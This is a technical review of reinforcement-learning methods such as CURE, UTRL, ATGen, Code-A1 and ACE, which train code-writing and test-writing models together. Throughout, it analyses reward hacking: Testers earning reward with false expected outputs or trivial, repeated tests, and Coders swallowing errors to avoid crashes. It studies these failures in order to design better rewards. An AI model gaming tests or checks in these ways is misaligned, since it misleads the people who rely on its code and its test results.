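CURE works "without any ground-truth code as supervision", as Wang and colleagues put it. Unlike O1-Coder and UTGen, it does not train on tests derived from correct programs, which are laborious to collect. It trains on 4,500 of the easier problems in CodeContests. CodeContests includes correct solutions, but Wang and colleagues use them only for evaluation.

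CURE still needs ground-truth tests for every training task, because its rewards for both code generation and test generation depend on them. Liang and colleagues make the same point in their survey, warning that a method that doesn't use a reference program may still rely on reference supervision. They also note that PyTester's Tester writes tests from a description and signature, but its training rewards require a reference program. When a trained CURE model supplies the tests for training another model, that training still depends indirectly on ground-truth tests.

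In effect, CURE replaces the missing reference program with one that the Coder writes. Once a sampled program passes all the ground-truth tests, the trainer can run it on any generated test and check whether it gives the expected output. If the program really is correct and the task has only one valid output for each input, it is enough to tell correct tests from incorrect ones.

Weak ground-truth tests make these rewards unreliable. Suppose the supplied tests for the "at most n" task use only n = 1, which expects 0, and n = 6, which expects 3. Program B passes both, so the trainer labels it correct along with A. T1 still earns 1, because A and B pass it and C fails. T2 now earns 0, because B is labelled correct but fails it, and C, the only program still labelled wrong, fails it too. T3 also earns 0, because both A and C fail it. T2, which exposes B's mistake, therefore gets the same reward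 as T3, which is a false test. The Coder also gets the same reward for A and B.

### Tasks that every program passes or fails

If all 16 programs are correct, there are no wrong programs to catch, so every test gets a reward of 0 and the Tester learns nothing from the task. If none is correct, the trainer has no trusted program with which to check the tests. The condition "every correct program passes" then holds automatically, and each test's reward is the number of programs that fail it. A test with an absurd expected output, which every program fails, therefore gets the highest possible reward. The printed formula has the same effect, because its rewards differ from these only by a constant, which normalisation removes. The published algorithm doesn't skip such tasks, so an implementation would have to add a step that does.

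CURE reduces the problem by training on easier tasks, but their difficulty stays fixed as the model improves. RLAnything adjusts task difficulty during training. Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this: when nearly every attempt at a task succeeds or nearly every attempt fails, the training objective for the model that judges the attempts (in coding, the Tester) puts almost all its weight on either the successes or the failures. If the Coder's success rate on a task is below 20% or above 80%, a language model rewrites the task to be easier or harder. The trainer keeps the new version only if the success rate moves in the intended direction and stays within the limits. For coding tasks, the rewriting model also writes new tests for the task, so some of the tests used as the outside check come from a model.

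### Comparisons with simpler training

The most direct experiment on CURE's reward replaces it with a simpler one that gives a unit test 1 if all correct programs pass it and 0 otherwise. This simpler reward estimates p_u alone. In the example, T1, T2 and the empty-list test that every program passes would all earn 1. A Tester could therefore earn the full reward by writing correct tests that catch no incorrect programs.

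Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 100 steps with each reward and evaluated the resulting models on LiveBench, a benchmark that includes coding problems. The last column shows μ, assuming that 80% of the tests are correct in both cases.

| Reward for a test | p_01 | p_00 | μ if p_u = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all correct programs pass | 42.2% | 14.7% | 0.43 |
| CURE's reward | 36.5% | 9.1% | 0.49 |

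With CURE's reward, wrong programs passed fewer tests, both correct and false. At p_u = 0.8, about four fifths of the gain in μ comes from the lower p_01, because correct tests are four times as common as false ones. Under the theorem's bound, the Tester trained on the simple reward would need about 28% more tests to guarantee the same reward precision. These figures assume that both Testers are equally accurate, which could favour CURE because the simple reward trains only for accuracy. However, the Tester trained on the simple reward would need a test accuracy of about 88% to reach the same μ.

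The differences are about six percentage points on one benchmark after a short training run, and Wang and colleagues report no margin of error. They are still in the direction the reward should produce, and CURE also performed better overall in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues also tried training only the Coder. Although both roles use the same weights, the model did not become better at writing accurate tests, so it gained less from Best-of-N. They then tried replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the samples that had earned positive rewards, which also produced a weaker model. In the example, fine-tuning would use T1 and T2 and discard T3, so the model would never learn to avoid the false test. Fine-tuning would also treat T1 and T2 as equally good unless the trainer weighted the examples.

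With the full method, the 7B and 14B models gained an average of 5.3 points on single attempts and 9.0 points with Best-of-N. These figures don't show whether a better Tester makes a better Coder, because CURE's generated tests never enter the Coder's reward. RLAnything provides more direct evidence, since its Coder's reward combines the final outcome with the results of the generated tests. Wang and colleagues used a 7B Coder and a separate 14B Tester and measured the share of problems the Coder solved:

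| What changes during training | LiveBench | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained models) | 31.3% | 26.9% | 21.2% |
| Coder | 38.8% | 31.4% | 25.8% |
| Coder and Tester | 40.0% | 31.7% | 26.5% |
| Coder, Tester and task difficulty | 43.2% | 34.1% | 27.3% |

Training the Tester added 0.3 to 1.2 points to the Coder's score, far less than training the Coder itself did. Adjusting the tasks added 0.8 to 3.2 points, so suitable task difficulty mattered at least as much to the Coder's performance as a better Tester.

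### Shorter reasoning for the Tester

CURE uses a modified reward for models that reason at length before they answer. Qwen3-4B, the reasoning model in the study, used an average of 4,711 tokens per test on LiveBench and 7,309 on problems from the competition site Codeforces.

Wang and colleagues first subtract the mean from the test rewards for a task. They then replace each reward with a number that depends on the length of the response:

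- A test with an above-average reward gets the median length of all such tests minus its own length.
- Every other test gets the median length minus the length of the longest test with an above-average reward.

Among the good tests, those shorter than the median get positive rewards and longer ones get negative rewards. All other tests get the same penalty as the longest good test. The trainer then scales up the positive rewards to balance the negative ones and divides all the rewards by the standard deviation. It also cuts off responses after 8,000 tokens.

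This doesn't quite meet the stated aim of penalising long responses without changing the sign of any reward. Suppose the model used 3,000 tokens for T1, 5,000 for T2 and 4,000 for T3. T1 and T2 have above-average rewards, and their median length is 4,000, so T1 gets +1,000, while T2 and T3 both get −1,000. After scaling, the rewards are about +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. T2 catches both wrong programs but gets the same penalty as T3, the false test, because its response was longer than the median. With 16 tests per task the effect is usually less extreme, but good tests with responses longer than the median still get negative rewards. The adjustment also ignores how many wrong programs a test catches once its reward is above average.

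After 50 training steps, the model's test accuracy still rose on all five benchmarks, and its responses shrank to 64.8% of their original length. On LiveBench, the average response fell from 4,711 to 3,067 tokens. Wang and colleagues don't report a run of the same model with the unadjusted reward, so it isn't clear how much, if at all, the shorter responses limited the gains in accuracy.

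## Rewarding tests that make the code fail

In CURE, the Coder's reward doesn't use the generated tests, so the Coder isn't penalized when one exposes a mistake. A competitive objective rewards the Coder when its programs pass the Tester's tests and the Tester when they fail. As the programs improve, tests that used to catch mistakes stop earning reward, so the Tester has to generate tests that expose the remaining ones.

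The simplest competitive reward for a test is the share of programs that fail it. In the "at most n" example, T1 would earn 1/3, because only C fails it, and T2 would earn 2/3, because B and C do. But T3, whose expected output is false, would also earn 2/3, because A and C fail it. A test that expects 7 for n = 5 would earn the full reward of 1, since no program returns 7. A Tester trained this way could earn the full reward by writing false expected outputs, whatever the Coder did. A competitive scheme therefore has to check the expected outputs or do without them.

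### Hard inputs and their outputs

Even an honest Tester has trouble making faulty code fail, because the inputs that expose mistakes tend to be unusual. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced UTGen, gives the example of a function that returns the next palindrome above a number. The faulty program in the example is right only for multiples of 10. A test with the input 123 and the expected output 131 would expose the mistake, but one with the input 120 and the expected output 121 would not.

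An experiment to measure the problem used 170 short Python tasks, each with a faulty program that passed between 50% and 95% of the task's tests. Models wrote tests from two prompts. One contained only the task description, while the other also showed the faulty program and asked for a test that would make it fail. The attack rate in this experiment depends only on the test's input, because it is the share of inputs on which the faulty program and a correct one give different outputs.

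| Model | Tester sees the faulty program? | Attack rate | Test accuracy | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | no | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | yes | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | no | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | yes | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | no | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

With the 7B model, the attack rate rose by 13.5 points and test accuracy fell by 16.5, so the share of tests that were both correct and useful hardly changed. When this model saw the faulty program, it predicted the correct output for about 37% of the inputs that exposed a mistake and 43% of the others. Two Llama models with 8B parameters show the same pattern, but the larger models do not. Qwen2.5 32B predicted the correct output for about 57% of the exposing inputs and 40% of the others. The trade-off therefore looks specific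 to small models, but the competitive schemes below all train models with 7B parameters or fewer.

UTGen's remedy is supervised fine-tuning. The model alters a reference program to make it faulty and proposes test inputs, and the pipeline keeps the inputs for which the two programs produce different outputs. The reference program supplies the expected output, and the model writes an explanation that leads to it. After training on these examples, 20.2% of the 7B model's tests were correct and exposed a fault, up from 14.7%. However, the faulty programs come from a fixed collection, so their faults don't become subtler as the Tester improves.

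### UTRL: telling programs from a reference solution

*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) takes the faulty programs from a Coder that is also being trained. In its method, UTRL, the Coder and the Tester both start as Qwen3-4B. The data are 15,249 competition problems, each with a reference program. The Tester is black-box, like CURE's, and writes a whole set of tests in one response, with its reasoning before each test.

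Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the Coder stays fixed while the Tester learns:

1. The Coder writes M programs for a task, and the Tester writes a set of N tests.
2. The trainer runs the reference program on the tests and removes those it fails.
3. The trainer runs the M programs on the remaining tests. The discrimination reward is the share of programs that fail at least one of them.
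4. A validity reward measures how many of the tests survived step 2. The trainer combines the two rewards and updates the Tester with GRPO.

After a pass through the whole dataset, the roles switch. The Tester stays fixed and writes a set of tests for each task, and the trainer again removes those that the reference program fails. Each program's reward is the share of the remaining tests that it passes. The two phases then repeat.

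If E(C, T) is 1 when program C passes test T and 0 when it fails, the rewards for a set of tests are

$$R_{\mathrm{disc}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[1-\prod_{T\,\text{valid}}E(C_j,T)\Big], \qquad R_{\mathrm{valid}} = \frac{\text{number of valid tests}}{\max(N,\tau)}$$

and the total is λR_disc + (1 − λ)R_valid, where λ sets the balance. The constant τ is a minimum size for the set. Without it, a single easy test would earn the full validity reward.

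The discrimination formula above follows the paper's description and its worked figure, where four of six programs fail a valid test and the reward is 0.667. The paper's printed formula has 1 − E in place of E, so it would count the programs that pass at least one valid test. In the running example, it would give {T1} and {T1, T2} the same reward, even though only T2 catches program B.

Suppose the Tester writes T1, T2 and T3, the reference program behaves like A, and τ is 3. The reference program fails T3, so two tests remain. B and C each fail at least one of them, so the discrimination reward is 2/3. The validity reward is also 2/3. If the Tester had left out T2, both rewards would be 1/3. In the Coder's phase, A earns 1, B earns 1/2 and C earns 0. Removing T3 breaks the tie between A and B that simple pass counts produced.

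Each set of tests gets a single reward, so GRPO makes every test in a good set more probable. T3 benefits from being in the same set as T2, although a set with a correct test in place of T3 would score higher on validity.

UTRL needs a reference program for every task but no ground-truth tests, and CURE needs the reverse. Each team presents its own requirement as easier to meet. Lee and colleagues, who developed UTRL, call pairs of tasks and solutions "readily available at large scale", while Wang and colleagues describe collecting correct solutions as costly and labor-intensive in the CURE paper. In competitive programming, where both teams work, archives hold plenty of solutions.

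### ATGen: faulty programs that get harder to catch

UTRL's Tester writes tests for a task in general. In Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, the Tester is white-box: it receives a task description and one faulty program, and writes a single test meant to expose that program. The reward is an equally weighted sum of three parts:

- The accuracy part rewards an expected output that matches the output of a reference program.
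- The attack part rewards a test that the faulty program fails, but only if the expected output is correct.
- The format part rewards putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places.

The trainer updates the Tester with GRPO. The faulty programs initially come from GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues used it to build 16,822 training pairs, each containing a task and a wrong program.

To make the faulty programs harder to catch, the trainer samples new solutions to the same task from GPT-4o-mini until it finds one that passes the Tester's latest test but fails the task's ground-truth tests. It then replaces the old faulty program with this one. Suppose the Tester is given program C, which returns the length of the list, and writes T1. C returns 4 instead of 3, so the attack succeeds. The trainer then replaces C with a program like B, which passes T1 but is still wrong. T1 now earns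 no attack reward, so the Tester needs a test like T2.

Li and colleagues sample ordinary attempts and filter them for programs with a hidden bug that pass the test. They chose this over telling GPT-4o-mini to write such a program because deliberately planted bugs may differ from the mistakes that models make naturally. Sampling and filtering takes more compute, so they compare an unconditional mode, which looks for a replacement every time, with an adaptive mode, which does so only when the Tester has already caught the current program.

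In both modes, GPT-4o-mini writes the programs but is never updated. Its programs become harder only because the trainer selects the ones the Tester fails to catch. ATGen therefore trains a Tester adversarially, but it is not co-evolution in the sense that both roles learn from the same executions. It also needs more trusted material than UTRL because it uses a reference program to check the tests and ground-truth tests to confirm that a replacement program is wrong.

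Li and colleagues also checked whether the choice of reward could remove UTGen's trade-off. They trained Testers without the replacement step, using different rewards:

| What the Tester earns rewards for | Test accuracy | Inputs that expose the faulty program | Tests that are correct and expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs and, separately, exposing inputs | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Only correct tests that expose the program | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
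| ATGen's three parts | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

Rewarding the Tester separately for inputs that expose bugs produced many more of them, but it predicted their outputs so poorly that the share of usable tests stayed at about 30%. Harder programs raised the share of usable tests by 0.6 to 3.0 points, depending on the mode and model size. With 911 test cases, the smaller gains could be due to chance.

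The trade-off also recurred when the trainer could make 30 attempts to find replacements instead of 10. This raised the proportion of hard programs from 17.1% to 23.7% and the share of exposing inputs by two percentage points, but lowered test accuracy from 74.1% to 70.7%.

### Code-A1: correcting the Tester's outputs

Code-A1 combines a learning Coder, as in UTRL, with a white-box Tester, as in ATGen. The two models start from the same Qwen2.5-Coder checkpoint, and the Tester first goes through supervised fine-tuning to learn the format of an assertion. Wang and colleagues keep the models separate because a single model that could read its own programs might write easy tests for them. For each task, one training step works as follows:

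1. The Coder writes eight programs.
2. For each program, the Tester reads the description and the program and writes eight suites of five tests. Its prompt refers to every program as "Buggy Code", even if the program is correct.
3. The trainer runs the reference program on every input. It discards a test if the call causes an error or repeats another test in the suite. If only the expected output is wrong, it substitutes the reference program's output and keeps the test.
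4. The trainer runs each program on the suites written for it and on tests that the Coder failed in the past.
5. It calculates the rewards, updates the store of failed tests, and then updates the Coder and the Tester with GRPO.

Let P_new be the share of new tests that a program passes and P_hist the share of stored tests that it passes. The Coder's reward is

$$R_C = \begin{cases}\tfrac12\left(P_{\mathrm{hist}}+\overline{P}_{\mathrm{new}}\right) & \text{if the task has stored tests}\\[2pt] \overline{P}_{\mathrm{new}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

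where the bar denotes the average over the eight suites written for that program. The Tester's reward for a suite combines its validity V, the share of tests that were correct as written, with a difficulty term:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}} = \begin{cases}\tfrac12\left(P_{\mathrm{hist}}-P_{\mathrm{new}}+1\right) & \text{if the task has stored tests}\\[2pt] 1-P_{\mathrm{new}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

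$$R_T = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)R_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

Wang and colleagues set α to 0.5, which worked better than rewarding only difficulty or only validity.

Program B leaves out values equal to n. A shortened suite contains T1, T2 and a third test, which has n = 9 and expects 3. That expected output is wrong, because all four values in [2, 5, 5, 9] are at most 9. B also returns 3, so it would pass this false test. The reference program corrects the expected output to 4, and B then fails. V is 2/3 because the Tester got one of the three outputs wrong, and P_new is 1/3 because B passes only T1. With no stored tests, the difficulty term and the Tester's total reward are both 2/3.

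The Tester gets difficulty credit for a good input even when it gets the output wrong, and is penalized for the error only through V. ATGen gives no attack reward for such a test, and UTRL discards it. Correcting the output lets the Coder still learn from the hard input, so the trade-off does less damage during training. The trade-off matters again when someone uses the Tester on a new task that has no reference program. When Wang and colleagues had the Tester write only inputs, it became much worse at writing complete tests.

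For the Tester, the comparison with stored tests only halves the weight of difficulty relative to validity. GRPO compares the eight suites written for the same program, and P_hist is the same for all eight, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. This leaves αV − (1−α)P_new/2, compared with αV − (1−α)P_new when the task has no stored tests. The Tester therefore gets no extra credit for writing tests that are harder than the stored ones. P_hist does affect the Coder, because its group consists of different programs that pass different stored tests.

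For each task, the Tester learns only from the group, out of eight, whose rewards vary most. This keeps its share of the training equal to the Coder's and favours programs with bugs that some suites catch and others miss. A correct program passes every valid test, so its eight suites can differ only in validity.

### The Mistake Book

The Mistake Book stores the tests that the Coder has failed on each task, with a count for each test. A failure adds the test or raises its count, and a pass lowers the count. The trainer removes a test when its count reaches zero.

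The Mistake Book mainly keeps the Coder from losing abilities it has already gained. The Tester writes new tests for each new program, and these may not cover a mistake from an earlier round. A program that repeats the old mistake could earn a full reward if the reward depended only on the new tests. Averaging the two pass rates prevents this. The Coder's scores fell without the Mistake Book.

The mechanism has no effect at first. Wang and colleagues train for 111 steps on 9,688 tasks, with 256 per step, so no task repeats for about the first 38 steps. Until then, every task's store is empty, and both roles use the simpler form of their reward.

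### A bug that the supplied tests missed

Wang and colleagues illustrate the Tester's progress with the threeSum task. The program must find every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without listing the same set twice. The standard solution sorts the list, picks the first number, and then moves two pointers inwards from the ends of the remaining list to find the other two. After finding a match, it must skip equal values, or it may find the same three numbers again.

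The Coder's program doesn't skip repeated numbers when it moves its pointers. For the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] and a target of 0, it pairs the first and last 1, records [−2, 1, 1], moves both pointers by one place, finds two more 1s and records the same set again. It still passes all eight supplied tests and all eight tests that the Tester wrote before training. Some of the lists in these tests contain repeated numbers. In one of them, [0, 0, 0, 0], the pointers meet after the first match, before the program can find a duplicate.

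After training, the Tester writes lists such as [−2, 0, 0, 2, 2] and [−6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. Six of its eight tests catch the bug. The other two, [0, 0, 0, 0] and [−100, 50, 50, 50], have too few repeats to trigger it. All eight expected outputs are correct, so in this case the Tester avoids the trade-off between catching bugs and giving correct outputs. Wang and colleagues chose this single example, and it doesn't show how often training produces such a result.

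This example shows how a white-box Tester can use the program. A black-box Tester could also have tested for duplicates, because the description says that the answer must not contain them. From the code, a white-box Tester can also see that this program checks for repeats in the first number but not in the other two. When Wang and colleagues hid the programs from the Tester, the average score of their smallest Coder fell from 57.0% to 55.0%.

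### ACE: crashes without expected outputs

*ACE*, in the ICLR 2026 programme, avoids the trade-off by dropping the expected output. Its Tester writes only an input, and a program fails if it produces an error, raises an exception or doesn't finish on that input. The argument for this approach is that a Tester can write ordinary tests only for inputs whose outputs it can work out, so once the Coder handles those inputs, the tests mostly confirm what it can already do.

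A single base model plays both roles, with a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each. A round of training has the following steps:

1. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs. The prompt for inputs contains the description but not the programs.
2. The trainer runs the programs on these inputs and on the ground-truth tests.
3. It keeps programs that pass at least 80% of the ground-truth tests and finish normally on at least 30% of the generated inputs. It ranks them by a score that gives a weight of 0.6 to the ground-truth pass rate and 0.4 to the share of inputs survived, and selects at most two per task.
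4. It labels an input desirable if some programs fail on it and others survive, and undesirable if every program survives. It discards inputs on which every program fails, because they are probably invalid.
5. It fine-tunes the Coder on the selected programs and then trains the Tester on the labelled inputs.

The last step uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO needs only a label for each answer, whereas DPO, which Sol-Ver uses, needs a preferred and a rejected answer for the same prompt. KTO therefore suits data in which one label is much more common than the other. A small penalty discourages long inputs. The results in *ACE* come from five such rounds.

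ACE's training loop needs no ground-truth code, as the abstract states, but it does use ground-truth tests with expected outputs in step 3. ACE therefore needs the same trusted material as CURE, although the abstract states that supervision comes only from execution. Only the tests that the model writes have no expected outputs.

The crash signal also misses programs that finish normally but give the wrong answer. Programs A, B and C all finish normally for n = 5, so ACE would label that input undesirable, even though it is the input that separates A from B. ACE would label an empty list desirable only if some other program crashed on it, for example by reading the first element without checking that there is one. In a sample of 100 generated inputs, about a quarter mainly tested formatting, such as irregular spacing. A program can also avoid crashing by catching every error and continuing,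 a risk that *ACE* acknowledges.

### Whether correct programs are protected

Like these schemes, CURE rewards its Tester when wrong programs fail, as long as every correct program passes. The schemes therefore can't be separated simply by whether the Tester attacks the Coder or helps it. The following table compares the rewards for individual tests in the running example. The UTRL column shows the discrimination reward for a set that contains only that test, with a reference program that behaves like A.

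| Test | Share of programs that fail | CURE | UTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: n = 6, expects 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| T2: n = 5, expects 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| T3: n = 5, expects 1 (wrong) | 0.67 | −1 | 0 |
| n = 5, expects 7 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the correct tests, UTRL's reward is CURE's divided by the number of programs. Both methods reward a test for making wrong programs fail. The reward in the second column also counts the failure of A, so the false tests score at least as high as T2. The reward needs to protect correct programs, and UTRL's does, as CURE's does, even though UTRL's two models have opposing goals.

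CURE gets this protection from the correct programs in the Coder's own sample, so it has none on tasks where every program is wrong. UTRL and Code-A1 use a reference program, which works even when the Coder can't yet solve the task. ATGen also checks expected outputs against a reference program, and it pairs its Tester only with programs that the ground-truth tests have already shown to be wrong. ACE doesn't protect the Tester's reward in any of these ways. It labels an input desirable if some programs fail and others survive, even if the program that fails is correct but slow. The ground-truth tests limit the harm to the Coder, but they don't stop the Tester from learning to write more such inputs.

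With this protection, the Tester can no longer always win, and the two roles compete only over the Coder's remaining mistakes. A correct program passes every valid test and earns the full reward, while the Tester can still earn its validity reward.

The competitive schemes differ from CURE more on the Coder's side, because in UTRL and Code-A1 a program's reward depends on the generated tests. If the Tester finds T2, program B immediately loses reward, even if no supplied test would have caught its bug. The threeSum program could have kept its full reward indefinitely under the supplied tests alone.

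This also gives the reference program more influence over what the Coder learns. If the reference program for the "at most n" task had the same bug as B, UTRL would remove T2 and keep T3. Program B would then earn 1, the correct program A would earn 1/2, and the Tester would earn its discrimination reward for making A and C fail.

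## Degenerate outcomes: trivial tests, impossible tests and forgotten bugs

A reference program can keep false tests out of the Coder's reward, but it doesn't make the remaining tests useful. Training can still settle into a state where one or both models earn steady rewards but learn little. The Tester may write tests that every program passes, tests that every program fails, or the same test over and over. The Coder may also fix a bug and reintroduce it once no test checks for it.

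### Three test suites under Code-A1's reward

In Code-A1, the weight α determines which kind of suite the Tester learns to write. If the Mistake Book has no stored tests for a task, the Tester's reward is

$$R_T = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)(1-P_{\mathrm{new}})$$

As before, V is the share of tests that were correct as written, and P_new is the share that the program passes after correction. Suppose the Tester writes three suites of five tests for the same faulty program:

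- The trivial suite has five correct tests, and the program passes them all.
- The demanding suite also has five correct tests, but the program fails two of them.
- The mispredicted suite has hard inputs and five false expected outputs. Once the trainer has corrected the outputs, the program fails four of the tests.

| Suite | V | P_new | Reward at α = 0 | Reward at α = 0.5 | Reward at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
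| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Demanding | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Mispredicted | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

At α = 0.5, which Code-A1 uses, the demanding suite gets the highest reward. If GRPO compared only these three suites, the advantages would be −0.27 for the trivial suite, +1.34 for the demanding one and −1.07 for the mispredicted one. At α = 0, the mispredicted suite gets the highest reward because the Tester isn't penalized for wrong outputs. At α = 1, the trivial and demanding suites tie for the highest reward, so training makes both more likely.

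At α = 0.5, a failed test adds as much to the reward as a correct output does. The demanding suite therefore loses its lead if the Tester gets two of its five outputs wrong, because its reward drops to 0.5, the same as the trivial suite's. Harder inputs increase the reward only if they cause more additional failures than additional wrong predictions.

### Tests that every program passes

A reward that depends only on whether a test is correct favours easy tests, such as the empty-list test that programs A, B and C all pass. When Wang and colleagues trained their 1.5B models with α = 1, the Tester converged on trivial tests. The Coder's training reward was high because the tests were easy, so a trainer should compare that reward with results on a fixed set of trusted tests.

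Nunez and Najafirad call this outcome "permissiveness collapse". Their method, CoVer, trains one model in both roles and rewards a test for the information it gives about which programs are good. Let y be each program's score on the ground-truth tests, from 0 to 1, and let E be the test's column in the execution matrix. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} I(E;y) & \text{if } \mathrm{Cov}(E,y) > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

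The mutual information I(E; y) measures how much knowing whether a program passes the test reduces uncertainty about the program's score. It is zero if every program passes the test or every program fails it. The covariance condition removes tests that the better programs tend to fail.

This reward excludes trivial tests but can still reward incorrect ones. Suppose programs A, B and C score 1, 0.6 and 0 on the ground-truth tests. Only B passes T3, which expects 1 where the correct answer is 3. B's score is above the average of 0.53, so the covariance between passing T3 and the ground-truth score is positive. Because all three scores differ, the estimated information depends only on how a test splits the programs into passes and failures. T1, T2 and T3 all split them two to one, so each earns 0.92 bits. CURE would give T3 a negative reward because A, the correct program, fails it. CoVer uses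 16 programs per task, and some of them usually have the same score, which makes the problem less severe.

In CoVer's experiments, a permissive test reward hurt the Coder only modestly. With a 7B model, the average score on five coding benchmarks was 35.9% with the information reward, 33.9% when a test earned a reward of 1 if all correct programs passed it, and 33.5% without a Tester. The 0.4-point gap between the last two is smaller than the 0.6-point difference between two independent runs of the full method, so the Tester trained with the permissive reward gave the Coder roughly no benefit, but the Coder did not collapse. CoVer's Coder is rewarded on ground-truth tests, so poor generated tests can affect it only through the shared weights. In Code-A1, trivial tests raise the Coder's reward directly.

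A Tester can also shift toward easy tests when exposing bugs becomes too hard. In ATGen, Li and colleagues compared naturally occurring bugs with bugs that GPT-4o-mini was asked to plant. In the adaptive mode, planted bugs raised the Tester's accuracy from 74.1% to 76.3% but lowered the share of tests that were correct and exposed a bug from 36.2% to 32.7%. Li and colleagues argue that the Tester optimized for the more reliable reward for correct outputs. In the unconditional mode, however, planted bugs lowered both figures, which doesn't fit this explanation.

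Similar problems occur in training for code repair, where one role plants bugs and the other fixes them. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that rewards based only on unit tests can lead to unrealistic bugs, and counters this by tying the generated bugs to reference examples.

Another possible remedy is to reward tasks of intermediate difficulty, as some of the self-play systems cited in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) do, but this may have little effect. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) compared a reward that included the repair success rate with one that checked only whether the bug was valid, and found a negligible difference. The suggested reason is that a single noisy success rate gives the bug-writing role little information about how to write a better bug. The instructions mattered more, since a plain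 request for bugs tended to produce trivial one-line changes, such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`, while instructions to remove substantial pieces of code produced more useful bugs.

### Tests that every program fails

The Coder learns nothing from a test that every program fails, whether the test's expected output is wrong or the task is still too hard for the Coder.

If the Tester earns rewards only for failures, this state can sustain itself. At α = 0 with an empty Mistake Book, every suite whose tests all fail earns a reward of 1. Once all eight suites for a program earn 1, the Tester's advantages are zero too, so the rewards give neither model an update that would lead out of the state.

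Code-A1's run at α = 0 was unstable but did not reach this extreme. Wang and colleagues report that the Tester's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible continuations, rose sharply. Nothing rewarded correct expected outputs, and the Tester found hard tests by chance instead of learning reliable patterns.

The combined test score is test accuracy multiplied by the mutation score, the share of deliberately altered programs that the tests catch. The Tester scored 7.14 after reinforcement learning at α = 0.5 and 3.94 at α = 0. The untrained model scored 3.63, and a Tester with only supervised fine-tuning scored 4.35, so reinforcement learning at α = 0 scored lower than fine-tuning alone.

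Wang and colleagues also removed individual parts of the method, again with the 1.5B models at α = 0.5. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more thorough tests, and the coding average also covers MBPP+ and BigCodeBench.

| Training | HumanEval+ | Coding average | Test accuracy (pass@5) | Mutation score | Combined test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.42 | 51.21 | 16.29 | 22.30 | 3.63 |
| Full Code-A1 | 72.69 | 56.95 | 27.05 | 26.41 | 7.14 |
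| Without predicted outputs | 70.69 | 56.59 | 11.18 | 21.72 | 2.43 |
| Without the Mistake Book | 69.66 | 55.78 | 25.50 | 27.41 | 6.99 |

In the version without predicted outputs, the Tester wrote only function calls, and the reference program supplied the answers. Training moved towards difficult tests faster, but test accuracy fell from 27.05 to 11.18, below the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues conclude that predicting outputs maintains the Tester's ability to write complete tests and prevents impossible tests that give the Coder no learning signal.

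The results support the first conclusion much better than the second. If impossible tests had deprived the Coder of its learning signal, its coding average should have dropped sharply, but it fell by only 0.36 points. Its MBPP+ score even rose, from 63.33 to 64.47.

False tests did more visible damage when ATGen trained a 3B Coder on tests from an untrained 7B model. The mean reward, which averaged a pass rate and two formatting scores, levelled off at around 0.7. Both formatting scores had reached 1, so the pass rate must have been about 0.1.

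Li and colleagues say the tests were not effective enough to guide the Coder. Wrong expected outputs probably explain much of this, since only 26.6% of the untrained model's tests were correct on their benchmark. At that rate, even a correct program would fail nearly three quarters of the tests.

A low pass rate can result from wrong programs, false tests or problems that are too hard. Running a reference program on the tests identifies the false ones. Tests that are correct but too hard need a different remedy, such as easier tasks or a reward for partial success. CoVer rewards partial success by scoring programs on the share of ground-truth tests they pass. Its coding average fell from 35.9% to 34.8% when it used pass-or-fail scores instead.

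### The same test repeated

A Tester that scores well with one test has little incentive to produce a different one. In CURE, each copy of T2 earns the full reward, even though repeating the test gives no new information about the programs. Suppose a group contains twelve copies of T2, two copies of an equally good test and two false tests. Each copy of a good test gets the same positive advantage, so T2 gets six times as much total reinforcement as the other good test. If the Tester eventually writes only T2, all the rewards are equal and the group contains no other test for GRPO to reinforce, so learning stops.

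Nunez and Najafirad call the underlying problem "concentration bias", because tests sampled from one model cluster around its most likely inputs. If k tests have an average correlation of ρ between their columns, their effective number is approximately

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Sixteen tests with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent tests. A trainer can detect this redundancy by counting distinct inputs and distinct columns in the execution matrix.

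CoVer samples 32 tests and keeps 16, favoring well-formed tests with a unique input and a unique column. This raised the coding average from 34.3% to 35.9%. Nunez and Najafirad attribute the gain to more precise estimates of information, but a test's information reward depends only on its own column and the programs' scores, so removing other tests can't make that estimate more precise. The gain more likely comes from the comparison within the group, where duplicates no longer dominate the update.

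The filter also assumes that tests with the same input have the same column. This fails for T2 and T3, which both use n = 5 but expect different outputs. CoVer would rank both behind tests with unique inputs, so it could discard the most useful test because a false one shares its input.

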